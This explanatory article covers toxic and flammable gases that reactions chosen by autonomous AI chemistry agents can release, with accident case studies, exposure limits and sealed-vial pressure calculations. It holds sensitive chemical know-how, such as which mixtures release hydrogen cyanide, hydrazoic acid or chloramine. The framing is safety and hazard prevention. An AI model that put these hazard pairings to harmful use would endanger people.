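# Hazardous Byproducts and Gas Evolution in Reactions Chosen by AI Agents

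## What can a reaction give off, and why does an AI agent's choice of reaction matter?

A chemical reaction turns one set of substances into another, and the new set can include a gas. Baking soda and vinegar are the kitchen example. Sodium bicarbonate (the baking soda) reacts with acetic acid (the acid in vinegar) to give sodium acetate, water and carbon dioxide, which is the fizz:

NaHCO₃ + CH₃COOH → CH₃COONa + H₂O + CO₂

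The equation balances, with fourteen atoms on each side. The substances on the left are the reactants, which supply the atoms in the products. If a chemist runs the reaction to get sodium acetate, then sodium acetate is the major product, the one that a written record of the reaction would list. Water and carbon dioxide are byproducts. The equation does not balance without them, because the reaction that makes sodium acetate always makes them too.

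Some substances in a reaction vessel never appear in the equation. When baking soda meets vinegar, carbonic acid, H₂CO₃, forms first and then breaks down into water and carbon dioxide. Carbonic acid is an intermediate, a substance that one step forms and a later step consumes. A side product comes from a different reaction that competes in the same mixture. One example occurs in the Chan–Lam coupling, which drug chemists use to join carbon to nitrogen. One of its reactants is a boronic acid, a carbon compound that contains boron. Some of the boronic acid oxidises instead of coupling, loses its boron and becomes a phenol, which is a side product. A reagent usually means a chemical that chemists add to make the change happen, though the line between reactant and reagent is loose. *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery*, a web page from the company Molecule.one, shows a version of the coupling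 with two such reagents, copper acetate and potassium carbonate, neither of which ends up in the product.

These distinctions affect how well anyone can predict what a vial will contain. Byproducts can be partly predicted by counting atoms. Subtracting the atoms of sodium acetate from the left side of the equation leaves one carbon, two hydrogens and three oxygens, which must end up in the byproducts. That count fits carbon dioxide and water, but it also fits carbon monoxide and hydrogen peroxide, and ruling out the second pair takes chemical knowledge. Counting does not help predict side products or intermediates, because the equation for the intended reaction leaves no atoms over for them.

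### Input hazards and product hazards

An input hazard is a danger posed by a chemical as supplied, while a product hazard comes from something the reaction forms. Much of a laboratory's routine safety work deals with input hazards, through toxicity labels, lists of controlled or banned chemicals, and rules about who may order what. Software can easily take over this work because it only has to look up each chemical. *Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of chemistry systems built around language models, lists controlled-chemical checks among the possible safety gates for an automated laboratory, along with protocol validation, resource limits and human approval of risky steps.

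A check that finds no hazard in a reaction's ingredients is weak evidence that the reaction is safe, because it misses substances that form during the reaction. Bleach and ammonia-based cleaner are both sold in supermarkets, but mixing them produces toxic chloramine vapour, which is an ingredient of neither. An ingredient check can also overstate the hazard of the product. Hydrochloric acid and caustic soda are both corrosive, but in matching amounts they react to form salt water. The danger also depends on the container, since carbon dioxide that escapes harmlessly from an open bowl will build up pressure in a sealed vial.

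### The loop in which an agent works

A language-model agent is a language model that plans experiments and calls tools or instruments to carry them out. Li and colleagues describe the model as a controller that interprets a goal, splits it into actions, calls tools, reads the results and revises the plan. In a synthesis laboratory, the agent first chooses a reaction class (a family of reactions that make the same kind of change), then the reactants, reagents and solvent. It writes a procedure that specifies what goes into each vial, the order of addition, the temperature and the duration. Software translates the procedure into machine commands, robots dispense and heat the chemicals, and an instrument measures the outcome. The agent uses the measurement to choose the next reaction.

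*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes much the same cycle for self-driving laboratories, which are automated facilities where software uses earlier results to choose the next experiment. It adds that a false statement in a text is undesirable, but a wrong command to a physical laboratory can damage equipment, waste scarce material or create a safety hazard.

A reaction's products could be checked at two points before the robot moves. The first is after the agent has chosen its chemicals, when software could predict what they will form and swapping a reagent is still easy. But whether a gas is a problem depends on the amounts, the order of addition and whether the vial is sealed, which aren't known until there is a procedure. So there is a case for a second check before the finished procedure goes to the instruments.

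An agent needs to consider hazardous byproducts before it runs a reaction, because the results come too late to prevent harm and may not show that a gas formed. Molecule.one's *Research Partnerships* lists liquid chromatography and mass spectrometry among the methods its automated laboratory uses to analyse results. When used together in the ordinary way, these methods examine the liquid in the vial, so they generally do not detect a small gas molecule that has moved into the headspace, the part of a closed vial that no liquid or solid fills. An agent could therefore run a gas-releasing reaction many times, interpret every measurement correctly and still have no data from which to learn about the gas.

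Forward reaction prediction, which predicts what a given set of reactants and reagents will form, is the natural tool for checking a reaction's products. Kumar, Kumar and Lagun (2026), in *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation*, describe how researchers began to treat a reaction as a translation from one string of characters to another, and how a model called the Molecular Transformer then learned reaction outcomes without hand-written chemical rules. Such predictors are specialised models, distinct from conversational language models. An agent built on a conversational model benefits from a predictor only if someone has connected the predictor and either the agent or a fixed rule calls it.

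The strings are usually SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of text. Acetic acid is `CC(=O)O`, which shows two carbons, one oxygen on a double bond and one on a single bond. The four hydrogens are left out because a program can fill them in from the normal number of bonds each atom makes. Carbon dioxide is `O=C=O`. The notation is compact and suits language models, but as Li and colleagues point out, a program has to rebuild the structure from the string, and different valid strings can describe the same molecule. A whole reaction also fits on one line, with `>>` between the two sides, but the notation doesn't require the sides to balance. The baking soda reaction is still a well-formed line with the carbon dioxide left off, and most models learn from records that omit byproducts in the same way.

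Kumar and colleagues cite 97.5% accuracy in product prediction for ReactionT5, a recent model, on its own benchmark. That figure measures how often the model names the recorded product, so it has little bearing on whether the model would mention any gas given off.

### What changes when the agent picks the reaction

Early demonstrations used well-known chemistry. In *Meet 'Coscientist,' your AI lab partner*, Stoughton describes a Carnegie Mellon University agent that read up on a set of Nobel Prize-winning reactions, designed a procedure and succeeded on the first try. Chemists had run those reactions for decades, so anyone could look up what they gave off.

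Projects in 2026 gave the model much more freedom. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes connecting the company's model GPT-5.4 to Maria, Molecule.one's chemistry AI and robotic laboratory, with the open-ended goal of improving one of several reaction classes. For the Chan–Lam coupling, a familiar reaction class, GPT-5.4 chose to focus on primary sulfonamides, a difficult group of starting materials. It suggested adding mild oxidants such as TEMPO, an additive the chemists found surprising. The mean yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%.

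A second project moved further from known chemistry. Сизов (2026), in *Нове відкриття в хімії, засноване на штучному інтелекті*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, describes how Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Maria proposed a one-vessel reaction that removes a single nitrogen atom from a molecule and so joins two common building blocks through a carbon–carbon bond. Chemists had deleted nitrogen atoms before, but a new one-vessel process has no record of safe use. The removed nitrogen must also end up in a byproduct, and established methods for deleting nitrogen from amines release it as nitrogen gas.

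In the first round of that project, the laboratory ran 384 experiments. Some promising intermediates formed, but the nitrogen stayed where it was. Human chemists tested the products and found that two of the starting ingredients, present together in nearly all the experiments, were incompatible. Neither the people nor the AI had noticed this beforehand. The reported consequences were a failed round and some lost time, but a check on products has to catch unforeseen reactions like this one because another could produce a gas.

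In the OpenAI project, human review did catch a similar problem. The chemists' largest correction was to remove dimethyl sulfoxide, a very common solvent, because they worried that it could react with the stronger oxidisers in the comparison set. Safety data sheets for the solvent list strong oxidisers as incompatible, so this hazard could be looked up. One catch and one miss are too few to estimate an error rate, but they are a reason not to rely on expert review alone, especially for new chemistry.

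AI agents that are free to choose reactions also often run them with nobody in the room. A chemist at a fume hood can see bubbling or an odd colour and stop adding reagent. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes a visit to the A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes and tests inorganic materials overnight with nobody present. When a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, the work stops and a sleeping graduate student gets an e-mail and a Slack message. Equipment can detect faults like these, but a slow rise in pressure or a toxic gas in the enclosure triggers an alert only if someone has fitted a sensor for it.

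Checks before execution can have the same blind spot. 张 (2026), in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, reports on a Google research prototype for biology that keeps a continuously updated digital copy of the workbench. Before sending a command to the robot, the prototype checks for needle collisions, attempts to draw liquid from an empty well, and mismatched containers. These checks cover the mechanics, which makes sense for the liquid handling it was built for, but this is also the right point to check what a reaction will produce.

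Molecule.one says its "dark" laboratory, meaning one that runs without people, can perform about 12,000 microlitre-scale experiments a week. The small scale limits the hazard, since a few microlitres of liquid can release only a little gas. But vials on the same robot share the same air, and an agent that misjudges a pair of ingredients can repeat the mistake across the whole plate, as it did in nearly all of the 384 experiments. After a reaction succeeds, chemists normally repeat it by hand at bench scale before publication, as they did with OpenAI's reaction for 14 pairs of starting materials. If the reaction gives off a gas that no instrument detected in the microlitre vials, people would be exposed to it at this step, in larger amounts and at close range.

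### How much of the loop agents run in 2026

AI agents now do most of the work of proposing reactions and much of the work of running them, within limits that people set. OpenAI calls its system "near-autonomous, not fully autonomous". GPT-5.4 generated and ranked thousands of proposals, and Maria turned the selected ones into detailed instructions, ran 10,080 reactions for the Chan–Lam project and analysed the data. People wrote the steering and grading prompts, chose four proposals for testing, corrected the plans, helped to prepare reagents and repeated the key experiments. The work took three months. *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI* reports that the later project took 31 days. Сизов reports that the AI needed three days for that project's idea and plan, and that Maria needed 30 minutes to lay out the 384 experiments. Chemists adjusted the plans before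 the first run, diagnosed the incompatibility and told the AI to replace the ingredient responsible. After that change, 37 of 96 reactions worked.

OpenAI's safeguards included a model designed to refuse requests focused on harmful applications, and chemists who selected the proposals, reviewed the experimental plans and kept control of the equipment. Because the refusals depend on a request's purpose, they would not block a well-meant experiment with a dangerous byproduct. Of the safeguards OpenAI describes, the chemists' review was the one that could stop such an experiment.

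Full physical autonomy is still uncommon. Li and colleagues sort agent systems into four levels and give 96 ratings, scoring faculties such as memory and collaboration separately. They place 39 at level 1 (fixed or advisory workflows), 48 at level 2 (agents that adapt their plans from computed evidence) and 9 at level 3, where the agent designs and runs a physical experiment and uses the feedback. None reaches level 4, at which an agent would set its own research agenda. Level 3 requires that ordinary operation involve no compulsory human decision, although people may still monitor the work and trigger an emergency stop. AutoLabs, which writes hardware-ready procedures, stays at level 2 because a person must verify each procedure before it runs. On this scale, moving up to level 3 therefore means removing the compulsory human check of the plan. The survey treats safety as a separate requirement,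 with a cap on the share of unsafe runs.

Evidence suggests that reviewing an agent's plan is still worthwhile. *LabApprentice* (2026) cites a study in which agents could call an automated chemistry laboratory's workstations as ready-made skills. The agents dispatched 607 protocols, and experts judged only 24.9% of them executable. *LabApprentice* links such failures to vessels, volumes and safety. Even an executable protocol can be unsafe, because a robot can carry it out flawlessly and still fill a vial with toxic gas.

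Some designers limit what the agent can decide. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), the agent selects and interprets measurements within limits that people have approved for the campaign, while the laboratory's own software controls the instruments. People can then consider the likely products once, before the campaign starts. A single review works less well when the agent may propose any reaction. The developers of these systems also hope eventually to run thousands of such projects in parallel. Chemists could not read every plan at that volume, so software would have to do much of the checking for dangerous products.

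## Which reaction types release dangerous gases or form toxic intermediates?

Some reaction types always give off a dangerous gas, and others do so only when a contaminant is present. In both cases, the gas usually forms when a simple bond change turns part of a larger molecule into a small, stable one such as hydrogen or carbon monoxide. The same few bond changes occur in reaction classes with very different names, so software that checks an agent's plan could search for these changes as well as for named reactions.

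The flammable range of a gas runs from the lowest to the highest concentration in air that a spark can ignite. An exposure limit is the highest concentration a worker may breathe, usually given in parts per million (ppm), where 10,000 ppm is 1%. Some limits are averages over a working day, and others are ceilings that the concentration should never exceed. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets the legal limits. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) recommends its own, which are often stricter, and publishes the concentration at which it considers a gas immediately dangerous to life or health.

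### Hydrogen

Hydrogen gas forms when a hydrogen atom with spare electrons meets one that is short of them. Hydride reagents such as sodium hydride and lithium aluminium hydride supply the electron-rich atoms. Acidic hydrogens, which are short of electrons, sit on oxygen or nitrogen atoms in water, alcohols, acids and many amines. In the equation below, R stands for the rest of the alcohol:

NaH + ROH → RONa + H₂

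Sodium, potassium and other reactive metals produce hydrogen gas by transferring electrons directly to the acidic hydrogens of water or an alcohol. The resulting hydrogen atoms then join in pairs.

Hydrosilanes, which contain a bond between silicon and hydrogen (Si–H), are a less obvious source. Many of them are stable enough to store in a drum. But in the presence of a base they react with water, and oxygen takes hydrogen's place on the silicon:

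R₃SiH + H₂O → R₃SiOH + H₂

The base is a catalyst, so it does not appear in the equation, and counting atoms would not reveal its importance. *Chemical Reaction, Hydrogen Release, Explosion, and Fire at AB Specialty Silicones* (2021), a report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), describes a "gassing triangle" of three requirements: an Si–H bond, a source of protons such as water, and a catalyst. A mixture with two of the three can look inert until somebody adds the third.

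Hydrogen is a colourless, odourless, non-toxic gas that burns in air at concentrations from 4% to 75%, so the danger is fire and explosion. Many reactions that produce it also give off heat. H2tools' *Chemical Storage*, a guide to materials that hold hydrogen in chemical form, warns that generating hydrogen in a heat-releasing reaction can be explosive.

Hydrogen often comes off later than a reader of the equation would expect. Chemists tend to use more hydride than the reaction needs and then destroy the rest with water or an alcohol, a step called quenching, so much of the hydrogen can come off after the planned reaction has finished. With metals, an oxide coating may delay the reaction until the coating breaks down. Soda ash and lime are often used to smother chemical fires, but NOAA's *Chemical Datasheet* warns against using either on burning chlorosilanes because they may release large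 quantities of hydrogen. Both materials are bases, and some chlorosilanes contain Si–H bonds.

### The explosion at AB Specialty Silicones

AB Specialty Silicones mixed batches of a waterproofing emulsion called EM 652 at its factory in Waukegan, Illinois. The main ingredient, XL 10, was a silicone polymer with Si–H bonds. Operators adjusted the acidity of the finished emulsion with a dilute solution of potassium hydroxide, a base. XL 10 and the potassium hydroxide solution came in blue plastic drums that looked nearly identical once the caps were off, with the chemical's name in small print on a label. The base was not on the batch ticket, which listed each batch's ingredients and steps.

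In May 2019 the factory made two batches back to back. Quality control twice found the first batch too acidic, so operators brought in the base. The CSB concluded that the operators probably left the partly used drums of base in place for the second batch. By the evening of 3 May, up to eleven lookalike drums stood near the tank, eight of them for XL 10 and two or three holding base. While charging the tank, an operator with nearly two years' experience probably mistook base for XL 10 and pumped it in.

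The tank foamed over and a fog spread through the building. When colleagues asked what was happening, the operator named only the first two ingredients on the ticket. Nobody recognised that the tank was releasing hydrogen, and no alarm sounded, so the workers did not evacuate. The shift supervisor sent one worker to open a garage door and another to switch on the exhaust fans. At about 9:35 p.m., before either had finished, the hydrogen ignited. The explosion killed four employees, injured a fifth and destroyed the building. Investigators never identified the ignition source.

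To find out which chemicals had reacted, investigators tested mixtures of those known to have been in the area. Only the mixture of XL 10 with the base and the emulsion's soap-like surfactant produced both a large amount of flammable gas and foam like the survivors described. The gas was hydrogen, and the test mixture overflowed its container within about 25 seconds. A separate blast analysis found that 41 to 42 pounds of hydrogen (about 19 kilograms) could account for the damage.

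The company already knew that XL 10 could release hydrogen, and both the safety data sheet and the batch ticket warned of this. In 2014 a drum of EM 652 had exploded when static electricity ignited hydrogen in the headspace, and the company's inquiry named the lack of a comprehensive hazard analysis as one cause. The CSB found that the company still had not done a thorough analysis. In March 2019 an employee had just begun to add a second drum to another batch when he read the drum's label, realised that it was a lookalike holding the wrong chemical, and stopped. Management then required in writing that two people check and initial each ingredient, but this did not prevent the mistake in May. By then, two gas detectors on trial elsewhere in the building had failed, and employees blamed silicone in the air, which can poison that type of sensor. The tank had an open lid and no vent pipe, and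 the ventilation may have helped mix the hydrogen with air.

The CSB then entered "siloxane" and "KOH" (potassium hydroxide) into the Chemical Reactivity Worksheet, a free program for checking which chemicals are incompatible. The program predicted that the pair could produce hydrogen. This suggests that such checks could be automated, but software that checked only the batch ticket would have missed the danger because potassium hydroxide was not listed on it. The CSB recommended listing every chemical that operators might add to a batch. An AI agent's procedure should do the same, including any chemicals the robot uses for quenching and cleaning.

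Federal rules had not required the company to run a process safety programme for these chemicals. OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) largely decide which plants to cover by listing individual chemicals, and neither XL 10 nor potassium hydroxide was listed. OSHA had used the two highest instability ratings to choose its highly reactive chemicals, but an earlier CSB study of 167 reactive accidents found that only about 10% involved chemicals with either rating. In 2016, during a delivery at MGPI Processing, sulfuric acid went into a tank of sodium hypochlorite (the active ingredient of bleach). The resulting cloud contained chlorine and led more than 140 members of the public to seek medical attention. Both sets of rules list chlorine, but they did not apply because the chlorine was a product of the reaction. The controlled-chemical lists that some designers give to AI agents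 would have the same weakness.

### Carbon monoxide

Carbon monoxide (CO) can come from molecules that already contain a carbon atom double-bonded to oxygen. In a formyl group that carbon also holds a hydrogen, and in an acyl group it holds another carbon. If the carbon's two single bonds break and the pieces on either side join up, the carbon and oxygen leave together as a gas:

R–CO–X → R–X + CO

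Some metal catalysts cause decarbonylation, the loss of carbon monoxide from a molecule, as a side reaction during an unrelated coupling. The equation for the intended reaction does not include this carbon monoxide.

In other reactions the gas is an ordinary byproduct. Chemists routinely use oxalyl chloride to turn carboxylic acids into the more reactive acid chlorides, and the reaction gives off carbon monoxide, carbon dioxide and hydrogen chloride for each molecule of product. They normally record only the acid chloride. People also overlook formic acid as a source of gas, since many laboratories keep it as a simple acid or an additive for chromatography. Concentrated formic acid slowly breaks down into water and carbon monoxide in storage, so suppliers often fit its bottles with vented caps.

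Metal carbonyls contain carbon monoxide molecules attached to a metal atom. Heat, light or a competing molecule can break the bond between the metal and the carbon, which releases the gas. Chemists sometimes add a metal carbonyl as a solid substitute for a cylinder of carbon monoxide. Any gas the reaction doesn't use stays in the sealed vial until someone opens it.

Carbon monoxide has no colour or smell. It binds to haemoglobin and so reduces the oxygen that blood can carry, according to NIOSH. NIOSH's *Carbon monoxide* lists a recommended average limit of 35 ppm with a ceiling of 200 ppm, an OSHA limit of 50 ppm and a flammable range of 12.5% to 74%. An older NIOSH page puts the immediately dangerous level at 1,200 ppm. The gas becomes flammable at about a hundred times that level, so it needs its own sensor, because a detector built to warn of fire could fail to sound while people were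 being poisoned. Ordinary ventilation is not a reliable substitute because the gas can reach dangerous levels within minutes even where the air seems to move well, as CDC's *Carbon Monoxide Hazards at Work*, which mostly concerns engines, warns.

### Hydrogen cyanide

When the cyanide ion in salts such as sodium cyanide picks up a proton, it becomes hydrogen cyanide (HCN), which is why cyanides carry safety warnings to keep them away from acids. HCN boils at about 26 °C, so it evaporates easily.

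Chemists also use masked cyanides, in which the cyanide group is bonded to another atom. That atom is silicon in trimethylsilyl cyanide and, in a cyanohydrin, a carbon that is also bonded to an oxygen. These compounds don't look like cyanide salts on an ingredient list, but they can release hydrogen cyanide when that bond breaks and a proton is available. Moisture is enough to make trimethylsilyl cyanide do this. DIC and Oxyma, a pair of reagents commonly used to make peptides, also release hydrogen cyanide, and this source can be even harder to spot because suppliers sell neither as a cyanide.

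Hydrogen cyanide interferes with the body's use of oxygen and can be fatal, according to CDC's *Hydrogen Cyanide*. NIOSH's *Hydrogen cyanide* lists a short-term limit of 4.7 ppm, an OSHA limit of 10 ppm averaged over a working day, and an immediately dangerous level of 50 ppm. The gas is flammable between 5.6% and 40% in air, according to OSHA's *Hydrogen Cyanide*, but it poisons people at far lower concentrations.

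Hydrogen cyanide's smell of bitter almonds is a poor warning. Haz-Map's *Hydrogen cyanide* lists an odor threshold of 2 to 10 ppm, so some people would smell nothing until the concentration was already above NIOSH's limit. Between 20% and 40% of people cannot smell it at those levels for genetic reasons.

Toxic gas often forms during workup, the series of washes and separations that follows a reaction. Chemists commonly wash a mixture with acid to remove leftover base, but the acid turns any leftover cyanide into hydrogen cyanide. Hydrogen cyanide can also form in a waste container that receives cyanide from one experiment and acid from another. A safety check that covers only the reaction step would miss both hazards.

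### Nitrogen and carbon dioxide

Nitrogen makes up most of the air, and people breathe out carbon dioxide. Neither gas burns or has a noticeable smell. OSHA limits carbon dioxide to 5,000 ppm but sets no limit for nitrogen, although either gas can suffocate people if it displaces enough of the air in a room. In a small sealed vial, the more likely problem is pressure, which depends on the amount of gas and the size of the headspace.

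Nitrogen gas comes from molecules in which nitrogen atoms are already bonded to each other, such as azides, diazo compounds and diazonium salts. Its triple bond is one of the strongest known, so forming it releases a lot of energy. That energy drives many useful reactions but also makes some of these compounds explosive.

Diazonium salts can form unintentionally. Texas Tech University's *Oversight In Transcription Of Written Procedures Causes Explosion* describes an accident in which someone left out a precipitation step when copying a synthesis from the literature. As a result, a diazonium salt formed, and it exploded when a researcher collected it with a metal spatula. An AI agent that converts published methods into robot commands often does this kind of copying.

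Carbonates and bicarbonates release carbon dioxide when they meet acid, and certain carboxylic acids release it when heated. Removing a Boc group, which temporarily protects a nitrogen atom during synthesis, also releases it. Carbonates are easy to overlook because they serve as mild bases in many recipes, including the Chan–Lam coupling with potassium carbonate. The coupling itself may release little gas, but if a robot later adds acid to the vial, any leftover carbonate will react to form carbon dioxide. If the solid has settled at the bottom, the gas may be released suddenly when stirring starts.

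### Hydrazoic acid from azides

When the azide ion in sodium azide picks up a proton, it becomes hydrazoic acid (HN₃), which is toxic and explosive. *Information Profile Sodium Azide* (Gregory, 1978), a review written for NIOSH, cites earlier work that compared the acute toxicity of hydrazoic acid vapour to that of hydrogen cyanide. The vapour can also react with exposed metal to form metal azides, some of which are extremely sensitive explosives. Even dilute sodium azide solutions have caused explosions after reacting with copper and lead in laboratory plumbing.

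Like hydrogen cyanide, hydrazoic acid evaporates easily. It boils at 37 °C, and its vapour can explode at concentrations above 15%, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Azide Explosion*. According to a process-chemistry paper quoted by Chemjobber (2011), only concentrations below 10% are safe from detonation. OSHA's *Sodium Azide and Hydrazoic Acid in Workplace Atmospheres* (1992) lists a far lower ceiling of 0.1 ppm for toxic exposure, although NIOSH's *Sodium azide* shows no OSHA limit in force. Gregory reports that the smell and irritation give too little warning.

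Hydrazoic acid is sometimes a planned intermediate. In the UC Santa Barbara accident, a researcher working alone at night was making an organic azide by a route that forms hydrazoic acid. The written procedure included detailed precautions, but the researcher had not been trained in it and did not follow it. The researcher moved an open flask of the mixture from the fume hood to an ultrasonic bath on the bench, where it detonated. The explosion seriously injured both eyes of the researcher, who wore no eye protection and took weeks to recover normal sight.

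Hydrazoic acid can also form unintentionally. On 17 June 2014, a graduate student at the University of Minnesota was making trimethylsilyl azide, a common reagent, when it exploded. The student suffered burns, glass wounds and temporary hearing loss, and the fume hood was wrecked. UC San Diego's *Trimethylsilyl Azide* reproduces a statement from the university's safety staff, who could not be certain of the cause. They thought that most likely either water had got in and allowed hydrazoic acid to form, or the sodium azide had overheated. The University of Minnesota's *Dangers of: Azide Reactions, Large Scale Reactions* (2021) adds that a change of reagent may have introduced the water, and that the thick mixture was hard to stir and could have developed hot spots.

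This case is less certain than the one at AB Specialty, where tests reproduced the reaction, but it is more relevant to what AI agents do. The student was following published methods with some changes. Kemsley (2014), in *More details on the University of Minnesota explosion and response*, reports that the solvent was polyethylene glycol, which absorbs moisture from the air. An agent tasked with improving yield will often try a new solvent, as GPT-5.4 tried new additives.

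The Minnesota staff also found that published procedures and safety data sheets sometimes contain too little information about such hazards, and the chemistry department planned to send warnings to the journals that had published the synthesis. Concern about the literature continued in *How Dangerous Is Too Dangerous?* (Treitler and Leung, 2022), an editorial by two process chemists at Bristol Myers Squibb that discussed a published procedure using sodium azide with acid and transition-metal salts. A model that learns chemistry from published procedures is likely to pick up their omissions too.

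Chemists can control the hazard when they expect it. In work that Chemjobber quotes, they added a base to keep any hydrazoic acid in the liquid as a salt. They also swept the headspace with nitrogen and monitored it with an infrared instrument, which detected no hydrazoic acid at any point in the reaction. Stanford University advises keeping azides away from water and strong acids, and its precautions cover setup, workup and cleaning as well as the reaction.

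### Bis(chloromethyl) ether from formaldehyde and hydrogen chloride

Bis(chloromethyl) ether, a volatile liquid that causes lung cancer, can form when formaldehyde and hydrogen chloride are both present. OSHA describes the reaction as spontaneous and says it could expose workers across a very large industry.

There is strong evidence that the compound harms people. The Report on Carcinogens' *bis(Chloromethyl) Ether and Technical-Grade Chloromethyl Methyl Ether* cites numerous studies of workers, in which the most heavily exposed had at least ten times the usual risk of lung cancer. It is less clear how much of the compound forms by accident. Ryan, Terry and Leffingwell, in *Bis(chloromethyl) ether*, report that NIOSH confirmed spontaneous formation in textile plants, but that others have disputed this source. Haz-Map's *Bis(chloromethyl) ether* gives an exposure limit of only 0.001 ppm,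 so even a trace matters, and it makes sense to keep the two ingredients apart while the dispute stands. The compound has a suffocating smell, but this is not a reliable warning at such a low concentration.

An agent could combine formaldehyde and hydrogen chloride without choosing either by name, so the reagent list may not show the danger. Paraformaldehyde is a solid that breaks down to release formaldehyde, and many reactions of acid chlorides produce hydrogen chloride as a byproduct. The vapours could also mix outside the vial, in a shared enclosure or exhaust duct.

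| Reaction type | Substance released | When it appears | Usual precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydride reagent with water, alcohol or acid | Hydrogen | During addition, and again at the quench | Add slowly; vent to a safe place; remove ignition sources |
| Hydrosilane with water and a catalyst such as base | Hydrogen | When the last of the three is added, including in cleaning or waste | Store bases separately; use vented containers |
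| Reactive metal with water or alcohol | Hydrogen | On contact, or after a delay if the metal has an oxide coating | Keep equipment dry; add in small portions; vent |
| Loss of CO from formyl or acyl compounds | Carbon monoxide | During the reaction; slowly in stored formic acid | Fume hood, carbon monoxide sensor, vented caps |
| Breakdown of metal carbonyls | Carbon monoxide | On heating or exposure to light, and when a sealed vial is opened | Open vials only in a fume hood; carbon monoxide sensor |
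| Cyanide salt or masked cyanide with a proton source | Hydrogen cyanide | Often at the quench, in an acid wash or in mixed waste | Keep acids away; separate the waste; hydrogen cyanide sensor |
| Breakdown of azides, diazo compounds or diazonium salts | Nitrogen | Often on warming, sometimes suddenly | Control the temperature; vent; avoid isolating unstable solids |
| Carbonate with acid, or loss of CO₂ from an acid or Boc group | Carbon dioxide | During the reaction, or when acid is added in workup | Add acid slowly with stirring, in an open or vented vessel |
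| Azide with acid | Hydrazoic acid | During the reaction, workup or cleaning | Keep the mixture basic; keep metals away; monitor the headspace |
| Formaldehyde with hydrogen chloride | Bis(chloromethyl) ether | Whenever the two meet, possibly as vapours | Keep both chemicals and their exhaust air apart |

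## How much gas and pressure can one small reaction produce?

A gas takes up far more room than the liquid or solid it came from. Chemists count molecules in moles, and a small laboratory reaction often uses about a thousandth of a mole, or 1 millimole (mmol). That amount of liquid water is less than a drop, but the same amount of hydrogen gas occupies about 24.5 mL at 25 °C and normal air pressure. In a sealed vial, the gas has to fit into the headspace, so the pressure rises.

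The ideal gas law gives the size of the rise:

p = nRT/V

Here p is the pressure the new gas adds in atmospheres (atm), n is the amount of gas in moles, T is the temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273.15) and V is the volume of the headspace in litres. R is the gas constant, 0.08206 litre-atmospheres per mole per kelvin. One atmosphere is normal air pressure at sea level, about 1 bar or 14.7 pounds per square inch (psi).

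Suppose a reaction releases 1 mmol of hydrogen into a 2 mL headspace at 25 °C:

p = (0.001 × 0.08206 × 298.15) / 0.002 ≈ 12.2 atm

The vial already contained air at 1 atm, so the total pressure inside is 13.2 atm. The air outside is also at 1 atm, so the glass and cap must withstand a difference of 12.2 atm, called the gauge pressure. Hydrogen suits the example because very little dissolves in the liquid.

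The added pressure rises faster than the volume of the reaction mixture. In a vial with a total volume of 3 mL, increasing the mixture from 1 mL to 2 mL doubles the gas and halves the headspace, so the added pressure quadruples to about 49 atm. The University of Auckland's *Reactions in Sealed Pressure Vessels* (2024) tells researchers to fill such vessels no more than halfway, and ideally only a quarter to a third.

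### Heat, dissolved gas and runaway reactions

Heating a sealed vial raises the pressure of the gas already in it and evaporates solvent. At 100 °C, the air and hydrogen in the example would reach about 16.6 atm. If the solvent were methanol, its vapour would add about 3.5 atm, for a gauge pressure of about 19 atm.

Solvent vapour alone can make a sealed vial fail. Jefferson Lab (2014) describes a 10 mL crimp-sealed vial, holding 3 mL of water and a non-hazardous material, that blew its stopper in a heating block at 150 °C, a temperature at which the vapour pressure of water is about 4.7 atm. The University of Utah (2024) describes a small capped vial of dimethyl sulfoxide solution that had sat at 140 °C for several days and burst after the temperature setting was raised. An agent that raises the temperature to improve a yield could cause the same failure without changing any ingredients.

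Some gases dissolve enough to lower the pressure at first. The gas law then becomes p = nRT/(V + KL), where L is the volume of liquid and K is the concentration of gas in the liquid divided by its concentration in the headspace. For carbon dioxide in water, K is about 1.7 at 0 °C and 0.83 at 25 °C. With 1 mL of water and a 2 mL headspace, 1 mmol of carbon dioxide adds about 6 atm in an ice bath and 8.6 atm at room temperature, so a pressure reading from a cold vial can be misleadingly low.

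In a perfectly sealed vial, the final pressure depends on the total amount of gas, regardless of how fast it forms. If gas can escape, the rate also matters, because a vent that can release the gas produced over an hour may be too narrow if the same amount forms in seconds.

The most sudden releases come from runaway reactions. Many reactions roughly double in speed with every 10 °C of warming, so their heat output climbs steeply, while the heat lost through the glass rises only in proportion to the temperature difference between the mixture and its surroundings. Beyond a certain point, the mixture heats itself faster than it can cool. If the reaction also makes gas, the gas forms faster as the temperature rises, and solvent vapour adds to the pressure.

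The University of Akron reports a runaway polymerisation, a reaction that links small molecules into chains, in a 40 mL glass ampoule. Within five minutes of heating, the temperature rose sharply and the ampoule exploded, cracking the fume hood's sash (its sliding window) in several places. The report attributes the explosion to the expansion of the nitrogen inside, but heating nitrogen from 25 °C to 300 °C less than doubles its pressure, so vapour or gas from the reaction mixture probably contributed.

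### What common vials can withstand

Ordinary glass vials have no pressure rating. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tells its chemists to ask whether the glassware can hold all the gas a reaction makes without exceeding 1 atm of gauge pressure. In a 2 mL headspace, only 0.08 mmol of hydrogen would produce that pressure.

Suppliers do give pressure figures for some vials and caps. Crimp-top vials have an aluminium cap squeezed around the rim to hold down a septum, a soft disc that a needle can pierce. Agilent strongly recommends a safety release cap on its crimp-top headspace vials above 45 psi (about 3 bar). Macherey-Nagel's *Crimp closure, N 20, alu., pressure release, silver, center hole, no liner* describes a cap of this kind, which breaks open along scored lines at about 3 bar. According to MicroSolv's *Pressure Performance of Headspace Vials and Closures*, the cap or septum is likely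 to fail before the glass, and standard caps without pressure relief fail at or near 10 bar.

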